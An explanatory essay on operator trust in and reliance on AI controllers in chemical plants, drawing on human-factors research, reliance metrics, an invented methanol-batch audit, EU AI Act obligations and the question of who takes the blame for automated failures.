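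Suppose that an operator starts with trust of 0.6 in the controller and self-confidence of 0.5, both invented for this example. The controller begins to make odd moves, and the operator's belief in its capability drops to 0.2. Over the next four periods, trust falls to 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225. The operator leaves the controller on for the first three periods and switches to manual in the fourth, when *P*, trust minus self-confidence, reaches −0.275. If self-confidence stays at 0.5, trust must then rise above 0.77 before the operator will switch back, although trust of 0.6 was enough to keep the controller on before. This could help explain why a controller that operators have switched off may stay off after engineers have repaired it.

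An operator with a self-confidence of 0.3 would never switch the controller off in the same situation. Trust would sink towards 0.2, leaving *P* at about −0.1, well inside the threshold. Low confidence in manual control may have helped the AI at Yokkaichi, where the staff said that a person cannot operate the two valves at the same time. Operators who know that the manual job is hard need little trust to prefer the controller. That preference may be wrong, because an operator who lacks confidence will also keep a bad controller on.

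Gao and Lee's work also suggests why the six months in advisory mode were useful. They distinguish automation that operators can observe at any time from automation that they can judge only while it is in use. In the second case, an operator who switches it off stops learning about it, and their belief in its capability drifts back towards their first impression. A sceptic who never turns it on cannot discover that it works. At Yokkaichi, operators could see what the AI recommended and what happened when they followed it, while still deciding themselves whether to move the valves. They could build trust based on the AI's performance before they had to rely on it.

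The formula fits its data well, partly because Gao and Lee adjusted it to those data. They simulated the choices of 24 people who had run a juice pasteurisation plant in a series of four-minute trials, with faults that grew worse in either the automatic or the manual control. After they searched for settings that improved the fit, the model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in four conditions. The high percentages in John Lee's experiments also reflect each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control, so they do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone.

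Later work in other settings supports the basic idea. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, both when managing a simulated warehouse and when detecting hostile ships. Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used the automation, but in the ship task their use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Patton also reviews earlier studies and concludes that trust and use are too weakly related for researchers to treat one as a measure of the other.

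### The replications

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the milk plant and repeated Muir and Moray's experiment twice in Japan. Twelve male students took part in the first replication, and six female and six male engineering students took part in the second. Lee excluded three people from the first analysis and two from the second because they let the plant crash.

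Muir had expected people to base their trust in a pump first on how predictable it seemed from moment to moment, then on how dependable it seemed in doing its job, and finally on faith that it would cope with future situations. Muir and Moray found roughly the reverse. Faith was the best predictor of trust at the start, followed by dependability, and then predictability at the end. In Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. In the second, it was the best at every stage except the end of training, when faith was. Lee and co-workers also reported failed replications in journal papers in 2021 and 2022. In both, dependability was the best predictor at the beginning, although in the later paper predictability and faith became more important with experience.

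The new result gives the performance view tentative support. People can count on a controller to do its job without understanding how it works, and predictability, the closest of the three predictors to understanding, mattered less. But the wording of the questions may have produced some of this result. Asking how far someone can count on a pump is almost the same as asking how far they trust it, so the answers were bound to agree. With nine or ten people in each analysis, the order of the predictors is also somewhat uncertain.

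The replications found a weaker link between trust and use. Muir and Moray had found a strong link in a group that ran the pump automatically only about 12 percent of the time. In Lee's first replication, people did so about 64 percent of the time, and the correlation between trust and automatic use was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation. In the second, people used the automatic pump about 27 percent of the time, and the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. Trust minus self-confidence predicted use little better. People used the automatic pump 31 percent of the time when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and 25 percent when it was lower.

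People didn't respond much to the quality of the pump either. In the first replication, average automatic use stayed between 60 and 68 percent in all nine combinations of pump and display errors. Some participants always used the automatic pump and others never did, and the faults seldom changed their minds. This counts against the view that operators will rely on whatever works. But the faults were small and some participants didn't notice them, so the experiments may be weak evidence of how people respond to an obvious failure.

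Errors in the display affected trust more than errors in the pump. In the first replication, average trust was 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it varied at random, while pump errors had no clear overall effect. The second replication showed the same pattern. Because people respond to the performance they can see, they could lose trust in a pump that was working as they had asked if its reading jumped about, and keep trusting a faulty pump if its reading was steady.

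All these experiments used students, who risked only a low score. Jieun Lee notes that research on professional rail operators found predictability important to their trust, and suggests that the basis of trust may depend on perceived risk. If so, the laboratory results may overstate how far good performance alone would secure trust in a refinery, where an operator who misjudges a controller can hurt someone.

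### Relying on what nobody can explain

Whether operators *should* accept an opaque controller is a separate question. The best-known argument that they should comes from a 2019 article on AI in medicine by the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. They were right to prescribe both because there was good evidence that patients got better. In other cases, plausible theories of how the body works led doctors to recommend treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when people know little about the underlying causes, they should not give up accuracy for an explanation, but should test a system rigorously for a specific task and use it only for that task.

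In some ways, London's argument applies better to a plant than to a hospital. Engineers can test a controller on thousands of simulated faults before it runs the plant, which doctors cannot do with a drug, and they can retest it whenever they change it. But the argument is strongest where knowledge of causes is poor, and engineers know a great deal about distillation. They knew enough about the Yokkaichi column to simulate it. They may not be able to tell why a neural network chose a move, but they can often work out what the move will do, and it is reasonable to expect them to check.

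The evidence behind an AI controller is also usually weaker than that behind an approved drug. A good drug trial compares similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment. The published results from Yokkaichi compare one column under the AI with the same column under manual control. This is probably enough to show that the AI saved steam, since the 40 percent drop was large and lasted through summer and winter, but not enough to show how often such controllers fail across many plants.

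London and Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable models, disagree less than their conclusions suggest. London objects to requiring explanations when that would reduce accuracy, while Rudin denies that interpretable models usually have to be less accurate. If engineers could write a readable rule that ran the butadiene column as well as the AI does, London's argument would give them no reason to prefer the AI. The staff at Yokkaichi had tried conventional control without success, which favours the AI, but nobody has reported trying a readable learned controller there.

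### Closed-loop AI in 2026

The other prominent cases from 2026 add less to the argument than their publicity suggests. Borouge, a petrochemical company, tested Honeywell's AI platform in an operating plant at its Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) describes this as a successful proof of concept that followed trials in 2025. It cites up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs, but these are estimates of what the technology could achieve, not results measured in routine operation.

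When Honeywell announced the platform in June 2026, Borouge was still planning further demonstrations and had not yet assessed whether to extend the system to the rest of Ruwais and its other sites. In several pilots, the platform predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms. That would give an operator useful time to act, but it doesn't show whether operators let the AI control the plant. The announcements include no figures for how often operators overrode the system or switched it off.

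Evonik's COMPAS system is in regular use, but it only advises operators. Besides the saving in steam, Evonik reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8 percent in the first applications. The team projects long-term savings of 9 to 18 percent. Operators must have followed at least some of the recommendations for the system to save steam, so the results are modest evidence that they rely on its advice, but not that they would let COMPAS move the valves itself. COMPAS also learned from simulations based on known physics and checked against plant data, which gives engineers more to inspect than a controller that learned from operating records alone.

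Of the three, only Yokkaichi combines closed-loop control with years of routine use. Honeywell planned to start selling its platform in the third quarter of 2026. Its use across many plants could provide the evidence that the performance view most needs, namely how long operators leave the AI on, what reasons they give for taking over, and what happens to the process afterwards.

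## The view that trust should match reliability

Many human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, think operators should rely on an AI controller when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They judge an explanation or a performance record by whether it helps operators do that. They consider acceptance the wrong target because the number of hours that operators leave a controller on doesn't show whether they were right to do so. For example, if the controller cuts the steam to a column because a failed sensor reads too hot, a good operator would take over, which would reduce the controller's recorded time in use.

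*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons not to maximize acceptance of AI advice. People now use AI for tasks hard enough that it makes mistakes, and someone who accepts all its advice accepts those mistakes too. They also can't do better than the AI alone, even with information it lacks, such as which sensor a technician replaced that morning. Advisers may also have their own motives. A financial adviser on commission wants clients to accept advice whether or not it is good, and a company that sells AI controllers may have a similar interest.

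Overruling the AI case by case works only if people can recognise its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, people do best to always follow an AI that is better than they are on average, and never follow one that is worse. In a plant, many errors will probably have a pattern. A controller that uses a drifting analyser will err in the same direction until somebody recalibrates the instrument, and an operator who knows about the drift can anticipate the error.

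### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the main ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. The operators Forbes and colleagues described, who gave MPC all the responsibility and stopped supervising it, were misusing it. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

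Lee and See treat disuse as a failure to use what automation can do, so turning off an MPC whose model is badly outdated doesn't count as disuse. The average uptimes of 86 and 77 percent for advanced control therefore can't show whether operators use it too little, because the hours when it was off may include both disuse and sound decisions to turn it off.

Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rarely the fault occurs. Suppose a system checks a pump every hour, and the pump begins to fail in one hour out of 1,000. The system detects 99 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of normal hours. In 1,000 hours, it will produce about one true alarm and 20 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms will be right about 20 times out of 21, even though the seller can truthfully advertise 99 percent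 detection.

Parasuraman and Riley also describe the abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate a task without enough regard for how people will perform afterwards. The operator is left with whatever the designers did not automate. Bainbridge (1983) notes that a process plant may automate normal operation and shutdown but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. Operators in such a plant would mostly see an AI controller doing well, and would have to judge it under the conditions in which they had least experience of it.

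### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can fail to match what automation can do. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. Suppose an AI controller on a distillation column makes the right move 98 percent of the time in steady running but only 60 percent of the time during start-up. An operator who expects it to be right 95 percent of the time in steady running is well calibrated for those conditions. If the same operator expects 90 percent during start-up, they trust the controller far too much.

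This operator's trust also has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. The controller's success rate falls by 38 percentage points at start-up, but the operator's expectation falls by only 5. Because start-ups are rare, a survey about the controller in general would probably not reveal the problem.

Functional specificity means that a person trusts each part of the automation according to how well that part works. If the sensor at the top of the column drifts, the controller's reflux moves may get worse while its steam moves stay good. An operator with high functional specificity would take over the reflux and leave the steam to the AI. This may be difficult, since Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a pump spread to its other function.

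Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen. If the AI controller at Yokkaichi performed badly in heavy rain, operators should trust it less during a storm and more again afterwards. Because trust changes only gradually in Gao and Lee's model, a brief fault could end before trust had adjusted.

People can learn to match their trust to a system's reliability. Lee and See cite a study in which air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A company that tells operators where its controller is weak may therefore lose less of their trust than it fears.

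### What an explanation can supply

Trust has three bases in Lee and See's account. Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and what they meant it to be used for. For an AI controller on a column, operators would learn about its performance from a year of data on product purity, and about its process from the measurements behind its moves. They would learn about its purpose by reading in a note that engineers had trained it to save steam at feed rates between 70 and 100 percent of capacity.

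An explanation of a single move mainly supplies information about process, which may be enough to catch a mistake. If the screen shows that the AI cut the steam because the bottom temperature was high, an operator who knows the temperature sensor has failed will reject the move. But people may also take an explanation as a general sign of competence, as Schemmer and colleagues note, and then accept bad advice more readily. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Heiko Claussen of AspenTech warned that a language model would make up reasons for a controller's moves. Such reasons could raise trust without giving the operator any true information about the process.

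Engineers can tell operators about a controller's performance and purpose even if nobody can interpret its neural network. For instance, they can show how well the controller did in past start-ups and say which feed rates its training covered. Lee and See recommend showing how past performance depended on the situation and which range of conditions the automation was designed for.

People also infer one kind of information from another. After months of good control, an operator may assume that the controller's method is sound and will work at a feed rate it has never handled. Someone who knows the range of conditions it was trained on has a reason to doubt this. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. Operators of an opaque controller should therefore have more than its performance record to judge it by, but they may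 most need a clear account of its limits rather than a reason for every action.

Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can judge when to rely on it. They leave open how much capability a designer should give up to make that judgment possible.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers now usually study reliance by giving people recommendations to accept or reject. The acceptance rate is the share of all recommendations that people accept. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as the rate at which people accept incorrect recommendations. Underreliance is the rate at which they reject correct ones.

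An invented example shows why the difference matters. An AI system in advisory mode recommends 100 moves, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, operators accept 70 of the right moves and 6 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85 right moves and 9 wrong ones.

| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted moves ÷ all recommended moves | 76/100 = 76% | 94/100 = 94% |
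| Overreliance | wrong moves accepted ÷ all wrong moves | 6/10 = 60% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Underreliance | right moves rejected ÷ all right moves | 20/90 = 22% | 5/90 = 6% |

Whether the explanations help depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right move gains 1 unit when the operator accepts it, a wrong one costs *c*, and a rejected move gains nothing. The total value is then:

Without explanations: 70 − 6*c*

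With explanations: 85 − 9*c*

The explanations add 15 − 3*c* units, so they do net harm once a wrong move loses more than 5 units. If a wrong move loses 10, the explanations turn an overall gain of 10 units into an overall loss of 5, and the company would do better to switch the adviser off. A loss that large is plausible in a plant, where a right move may save a little steam and a wrong one may spoil hours of production.

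Counting correct decisions would hide this harm, because the operators make 74 correct decisions without explanations and 86 with them, if rejecting a wrong move counts as correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's decisions, while 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance.

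Overreliance has a weakness of its own as a measure, because an operator who accepts a wrong move may have been about to make it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Two ratios then describe how people respond when they and the AI disagree:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

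Relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each. In the invented example, suppose also that the operators' own first choice is right in 60 of the 90 cases where the AI is right, and in 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. In the other 5 cases where the AI is wrong, they make the same mistake as the AI. They always keep their first choice when the AI agrees with it.

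Without explanations, the operators correct 10 of their 30 mistakes, a relative AI reliance of 33 percent. They also keep four of the five right moves that the AI contradicts, a relative self-reliance of 80 percent. With explanations, they correct 25 of the 30 mistakes, which raises relative AI reliance to 83 percent, but they keep only one of the five right moves, which lowers relative self-reliance to 20 percent.

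Researchers calculate overreliance in different ways. One formula in Raees and Papangelis divides the number of correct first decisions that people change because of wrong advice by the number of cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. The example has 35 such disagreements, so overreliance would be 3 percent without explanations and 11 percent with them, instead of 60 and 90. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of disagreement, because agreement doesn't clearly show that a person relied on the system. Readers can't compare figures from two studies without checking what each study divided by.

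The example is invented, but *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. With explanations, people agreed with the AI more and made more correct decisions, but their relative self-reliance fell by about half or more.

These measures suit advisory mode much better than closed loop, where the controller moves the valve without first making a recommendation. Reliance in a plant can also be partial. For example, an operator might clamp some of a controller's limits and leave it running. Engineers could partly solve these problems by pausing a simulator and asking operators for their own move before showing them the AI's. But asking first may change how much operators rely on the AI, since Spillner and colleagues found that making people decide first increased overreliance in their task. Questionnaires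 are no substitute, because reported trust was again only weakly related to what people did.

It is also uncertain how well the existing results apply to control rooms. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Few studies tracked how reliance changes as people get to know a system, which may take a plant operator months.

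### Failures too rare to observe

A serious objection to this view is that operators can't match their trust to failures they never see. Even a clean four-year record like Yokkaichi's is little help. A controller that fails at random once in 20 years on average has an 82 percent chance of running for four years without a failure, and a controller that fails once in 100 years has a 96 percent chance. Operators can hardly tell the two apart from experience, although the first fails five times as often.

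A good record also gives people less reason to keep watching. Lee and See review experiments in which people monitoring highly reliable automation detected almost all of its failures when they had nothing else to do, but were poor at detecting them when they had other tasks. The results were the same with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Some of this inattention may be sensible, since watching takes time that an operator could spend on something more likely to go wrong. An operator whose trust is right on average could therefore still miss an important failure.

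The reply is that a company can use simulators and drills to show operators failures they would otherwise not see. The 20 faults that Vyas and Mercangöz injected into their simulated acetone plant would make useful exercises. Operators could see which faults the AI agents handled, which ones stopped the plant, and what the screens looked like shortly before it stopped. Short periods of manual control may help too. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people who took back a monitoring task for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting later automation failures. In a plant, manual control might also slow the loss of manual skill.

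The reply works better for faults that engineers already know about. If they train the AI controller and the operators on the same simulator, any fault that the simulator gets wrong may leave both unprepared. Drills also have to make failures much more common than they are in the plant, or operators would see too few to learn from in an afternoon. Operators could then expect the controller to fail every day and switch it off without good reason.

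A drill can teach operators what a failure looks like, but not how often to expect one. Engineers can estimate the failure rate from large numbers of simulated faults or from the records of many plants, but an operator at a single plant has no good way to check their estimate.

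## The view that inspection is a job for engineers and regulators

Operators already depend on equipment they don't inspect. When high pressure trips a column, the operator relies on an interlock that engineers designed and tested, without needing to have read its logic. The fourth view holds that operators should be able to rely on an AI controller in the same way. Engineers are better placed than operators to estimate how often the controller will fail, and they can spend weeks examining it, while an operator may have only minutes during an upset.

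People who hold this view also think operators don't decide whether a plant adopts an AI controller. The company decides whether to buy it, an insurer can charge more to cover the plant, and a regulator may be able to forbid the installation. If all three are satisfied, operators will receive the controller and some training, much as they received the DCS, and most will use it.

### Comprehensibility and traceability

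*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, names two requirements for running a highly automated plant safely. Comprehensibility means operators can understand and predict the automation well enough to rely on it appropriately. Traceability means regulators and licence holders (the companies licensed to run nuclear plants) can find out how and why the automation failed, so they can prevent a repeat.

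A controller can be traceable without being comprehensible, or the reverse. Engineers may be able to trace every action of a neural network that the crew cannot understand, while a simple rule whose actions are not logged may be easy to follow but impossible to investigate. The fourth view relies on traceability and requires little comprehensibility. Skraaning and colleagues treat both as central, and their main example is automation that a regulator accepted even though its users knew nothing about it.

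The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply after takeoff. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots fought a system their manual did not mention. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board. Boeing had presented MCAS to the American aviation regulator as an addition to an existing system, after noting internally that calling it new might mean more certification and training. The regulator agreed to leave it out of the manual.

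MCAS was not AI. It followed a rule that engineers had written, and investigators traced both failures, but only after the crashes. The case shows that a traceable design does not prevent accidents if inspectors look only at what the manufacturer points out. It also gives the fourth view some support, because thorough, independent auditors could have questioned a design in which one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down.

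Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that hidden automation is always wrong. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without alerting the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers aren't expected to take over from stability control when it fails, but the 737 pilots had to take over from MCAS, and plant operators are usually in a position closer to the pilots'.

### Investigating one bad batch

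An invented batch of methanol shows which records an audit needs. A column removes water from the methanol for ten hours, ending at 04:30, while an AI controller sets the reflux in closed loop. The product may contain at most 0.10 percent water, but the laboratory finds 0.13 percent. The DCS shows low reflux for two of the ten hours. Methanol produced in those two hours contained 0.45 percent water, and the rest contained 0.05 percent. At a steady production rate, the average is:

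(8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.45) ÷ 10 = 0.13 percent

The DCS trend doesn't show why the reflux fell. The engineers turn to six other records.

| Record | What the engineers find |
|---|---|
| Logged actions | At 02:00 the AI controller cut the reflux from 5.0 to 4.2 tonnes an hour. |
| Logged inputs | A thermometer near the top of the column read 1.5 K lower than the one beside it, which made the methanol look purer than it was. |
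| Model versions | Version 8 had replaced version 7 six days earlier, after retraining. |
| Overrides | The operator restored the reflux at 03:00 and gave control back at 03:30. The controller then cut the reflux again. |
| Test evidence | Version 7 had passed a test with a drifting thermometer. Nobody had run that test on version 8. |
| Change control | The approval form called the retraining routine, so the site did not ask for the full set of tests. |

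The engineers can use the saved versions and logged inputs to replay the night, which an operator could not have done during the shift. Given the same readings, version 7 cuts the reflux by 0.1 tonnes an hour and version 8 cuts it by 0.8. When the engineers correct the faulty reading by 1.5 K, version 8 doesn't change the reflux. They now know, without having to interpret either neural network, that the retraining made the controller too sensitive to one thermometer.

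A replay works only if the log contains everything that affected the move, including any scaling of the measurements, any memory the controller carries over from earlier steps, and any random numbers it used. A replay also gives only the controller's next move. The engineers need a simulator to learn what the column would have done afterwards.

Incomplete records could lead them to blame the wrong person. If the operator had kept manual control after 03:00, only one hour's product would have been poor. The average would have been (9 × 0.05 + 0.45) ÷ 10 = 0.09 percent, and the batch would have passed. Someone who read only the override log might conclude that the operator spoiled the batch by giving control back. The version and test records point to the engineers who released version 8.

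The override record should therefore include the operator's reason, but reasons entered by hand can be unreliable. Zandi, Young and Kuruppu (2025), in *AI in Chemical Engineering*, describe a glove factory in Sri Lanka where workers near the end of the third shift recorded inflated production numbers to meet their targets, and where staff frequently falsified records of latex use. An operator who gave control back because a supervisor wanted to save steam may not write that down.

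### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such a system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't list what a plant controller should record, since it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A provider could log only notable events, which might not be enough to replay the methanol batch. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, which is a short time for tracing a fault that develops over years.

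Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could make it dangerous. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act therefore requires both that high-risk systems be audited and that operators understand them.

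Most AI controllers in process plants will probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which could cover a power station but would not normally cover a refinery or chemical plant. The Act also covers safety components of certain regulated products, such as some pressure equipment, if the product needs a third-party assessment. Both provisions apply only if the controller is a safety component.

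The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to clarify that term. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the introductory text, this excludes systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that saves steam has no safety function, but a bad move could raise the pressure in the column. Whether that endangers anyone depends largely on the interlock.

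The European Commission's examples suggest the same reading. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines from the high-risk category because the existing safety systems keep working independently. It also excludes a system that forecasts electricity demand because other equipment handles the core safety functions. By this reasoning, the controller at Yokkaichi would probably not be high-risk if the plant were in Europe.

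Whether a system operates in closed loop may also matter. Among the road traffic examples, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. The examples on grid data are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check.

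These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared in May, before the amendment, and were still in draft in September. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out another condition in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). For infrastructure, the rules apply only if the authorities have designated the company using the system as a critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one power station and not at another.

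None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

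A type of system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay in use without meeting them until someone significantly changes its design. A company that retrains its controller every few months will need to know whether retraining counts as such a change. For systems already under the rules, changes the provider planned for in the original assessment are not substantial modifications, so a provider might be able to get scheduled retraining approved in advance.

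The law therefore helps the fourth view less than its supporters might hope. An independent interlock is good engineering, but in Europe it may put the controller outside the rules on logging. The interlock would protect people and equipment, but the methanol would still be off-spec. In most plants, the company's own engineers would have to decide to keep the records. Zandi and colleagues similarly conclude that in manufacturing generally, regulation lags well behind the technology and companies often have to govern themselves.

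### Guidance on plants and functional safety

Most other official texts on AI in plants are advisory. The December 2025 guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners would help most with the methanol batch because it gives advice on logging, but companies don't have to follow it.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper offers principles and sets no new requirements. It advises developers to consider, among other things, how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. Skraaning and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a nuclear regulator would accept technology that the crews using it could not understand. The paper's principles are too general to settle that question for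 a particular design.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment such as interlocks working correctly. The report covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. Yokkaichi uses the second arrangement. Technical reports only provide information, and ISO and IEC planned a separate specification, TS 22440, to set requirements.

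Japan's guidelines are the most specific to process plants. The government bodies responsible for industry, labour and fire safety issued them in 2020 and revised them in 2021. Under them, a company starts from what it needs the AI to achieve in the plant, then derives requirements for the AI's output, and then for the data and the model. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials checked their AI controller, which is in routine use, against these guidelines.

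Older safety law may do more than any of these texts to control retraining. The American rule on process safety management requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them, and to inform and train the operators whose work is affected. On a plain reading, retraining a controller so that it behaves differently is a change in technology. If so, version 8 should not have gone into service as a routine update, and the operator should have known about it before the night shift.

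### What executives and workers object to

If the fourth view is right, the main obstacles to adoption will be those that companies care about. A survey of energy and chemicals executives by Schneider Electric, which sells automation, fits this fairly well. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that 44 percent called autonomous operations a critical priority for the next decade. In North America, nearly 90 percent called autonomy a high priority for the next five years. The leading obstacle was upfront cost, which nearly 60 percent of American executives named as a top barrier. Executives also often mentioned the difficulty of connecting AI to old control systems.

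Resistance to organisational change was a key obstacle for 27 percent of respondents. Some of this resistance may come from operators who won't use a controller they can't understand, but it could equally come from managers protecting their budgets or unions protecting jobs. Because the survey asked executives, it is better evidence of what delays a purchase than of why operators switch a controller off.

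Workers can also resist a machine for reasons that have nothing to do with inspection. At the Sri Lankan glove factory, a worker who feared for his job cut the data cable of a newly delivered robot. The factory then formed a team of operators, supervisors and engineers and trained them to install, run and repair the robots. Zandi and colleagues report that this replaced apprehension with a sense of ownership, and that nobody lost their job. An audit of the robot's software would not have reassured the man who cut the cable, and an explanation of its movements probably wouldn't have either.

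Evonik and Siemens are jointly developing AI functions for chemical plants. They plan to run them first in observing or advisory mode and later in closed loop within safety limits. They are also redefining the roles and responsibilities of operators and engineers. This fits the fourth view, since the companies would decide who is responsible for the controller before it operates the valves.

### How air traffic controllers learn what to trust

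The findings of even a good audit have to reach the people on shift. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how this happens in British air traffic control. They observed work in two operations rooms and training in simulators, and interviewed 12 controllers as well as instructors at a training college. The controllers use software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. One said at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged for a climbing aircraft were never real, and controllers had to get good at weeding those out. Another said a tool was 90 percent "spot on" and had learned where to be careful with the rest.

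Controllers acquired this knowledge through experience and training, and from one another. They work in fixed groups called watches, whose members share tips and observe how each other use the tools. Different watches use the same tool in somewhat different ways. Procter and Rouncefield call the result "trust contours", meaning that a controller trusts a tool more in some situations than in others and keeps adjusting the boundaries between them. They consider this informal learning as important as formal training, and say little about written procedures.

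This partly supports the fourth view. The controllers keep aircraft apart safely with imperfect tools, and they seem to judge those tools mostly by their behavior. A plant could use the same channels to pass on what its engineers find. After the methanol batch, the useful message for the next shift would be that version 8 cuts the reflux too far when the two thermometers disagree. An operator can act on that without knowing anything about neural networks.

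But Procter and Rouncefield themselves conclude that explainable AI will be critical for future AI agents, because controllers will have to connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances that produce it. This is a forecast, since the controllers in the study were using existing tools, but it is a reasonable one. A conflict detector makes the same sort of mistake often enough for the controllers on a watch to learn it, while an AI controller may make each of its mistakes only once, or make new ones after retraining. The study also concerns tools that give advice, so the controllers could ignore a false warning with little consequence.

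### Who takes the blame

The most serious objection to the fourth view is that operators may have to answer for a system that only other people can inspect. Suppose a controller saves $500 a shift but spoils a batch worth $50,000 once in 1,000 shifts. The average loss is $50 a shift, so the company gains $450 a shift and should keep using the controller. But an operator who works 200 shifts a year has about an 18 percent chance each year of being on duty when a batch is spoiled. The operator gets none of the savings and may face a disciplinary hearing over the lost batch. It is therefore sensible for the operator to refuse to use the controller, even though the audit is correct and the company benefits from it.

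The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this position in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, despite having little control over what it did.

Good records can protect operators, but only if the operator or a union can see them and whoever investigates also looks at how version 8 came to be approved. An investigator without logs might assume that the person on shift lowered the reflux, whereas the operator could use logs to show that the AI did it and that a person noticed within an hour. But the same logs show the operator giving control back at 03:30, and the company holds them.

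The law offers some help. Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that made operators responsible for such a controller but punished them for stopping it would have trouble meeting this duty. But most plant controllers are probably not high-risk, so the duty would not apply to them.

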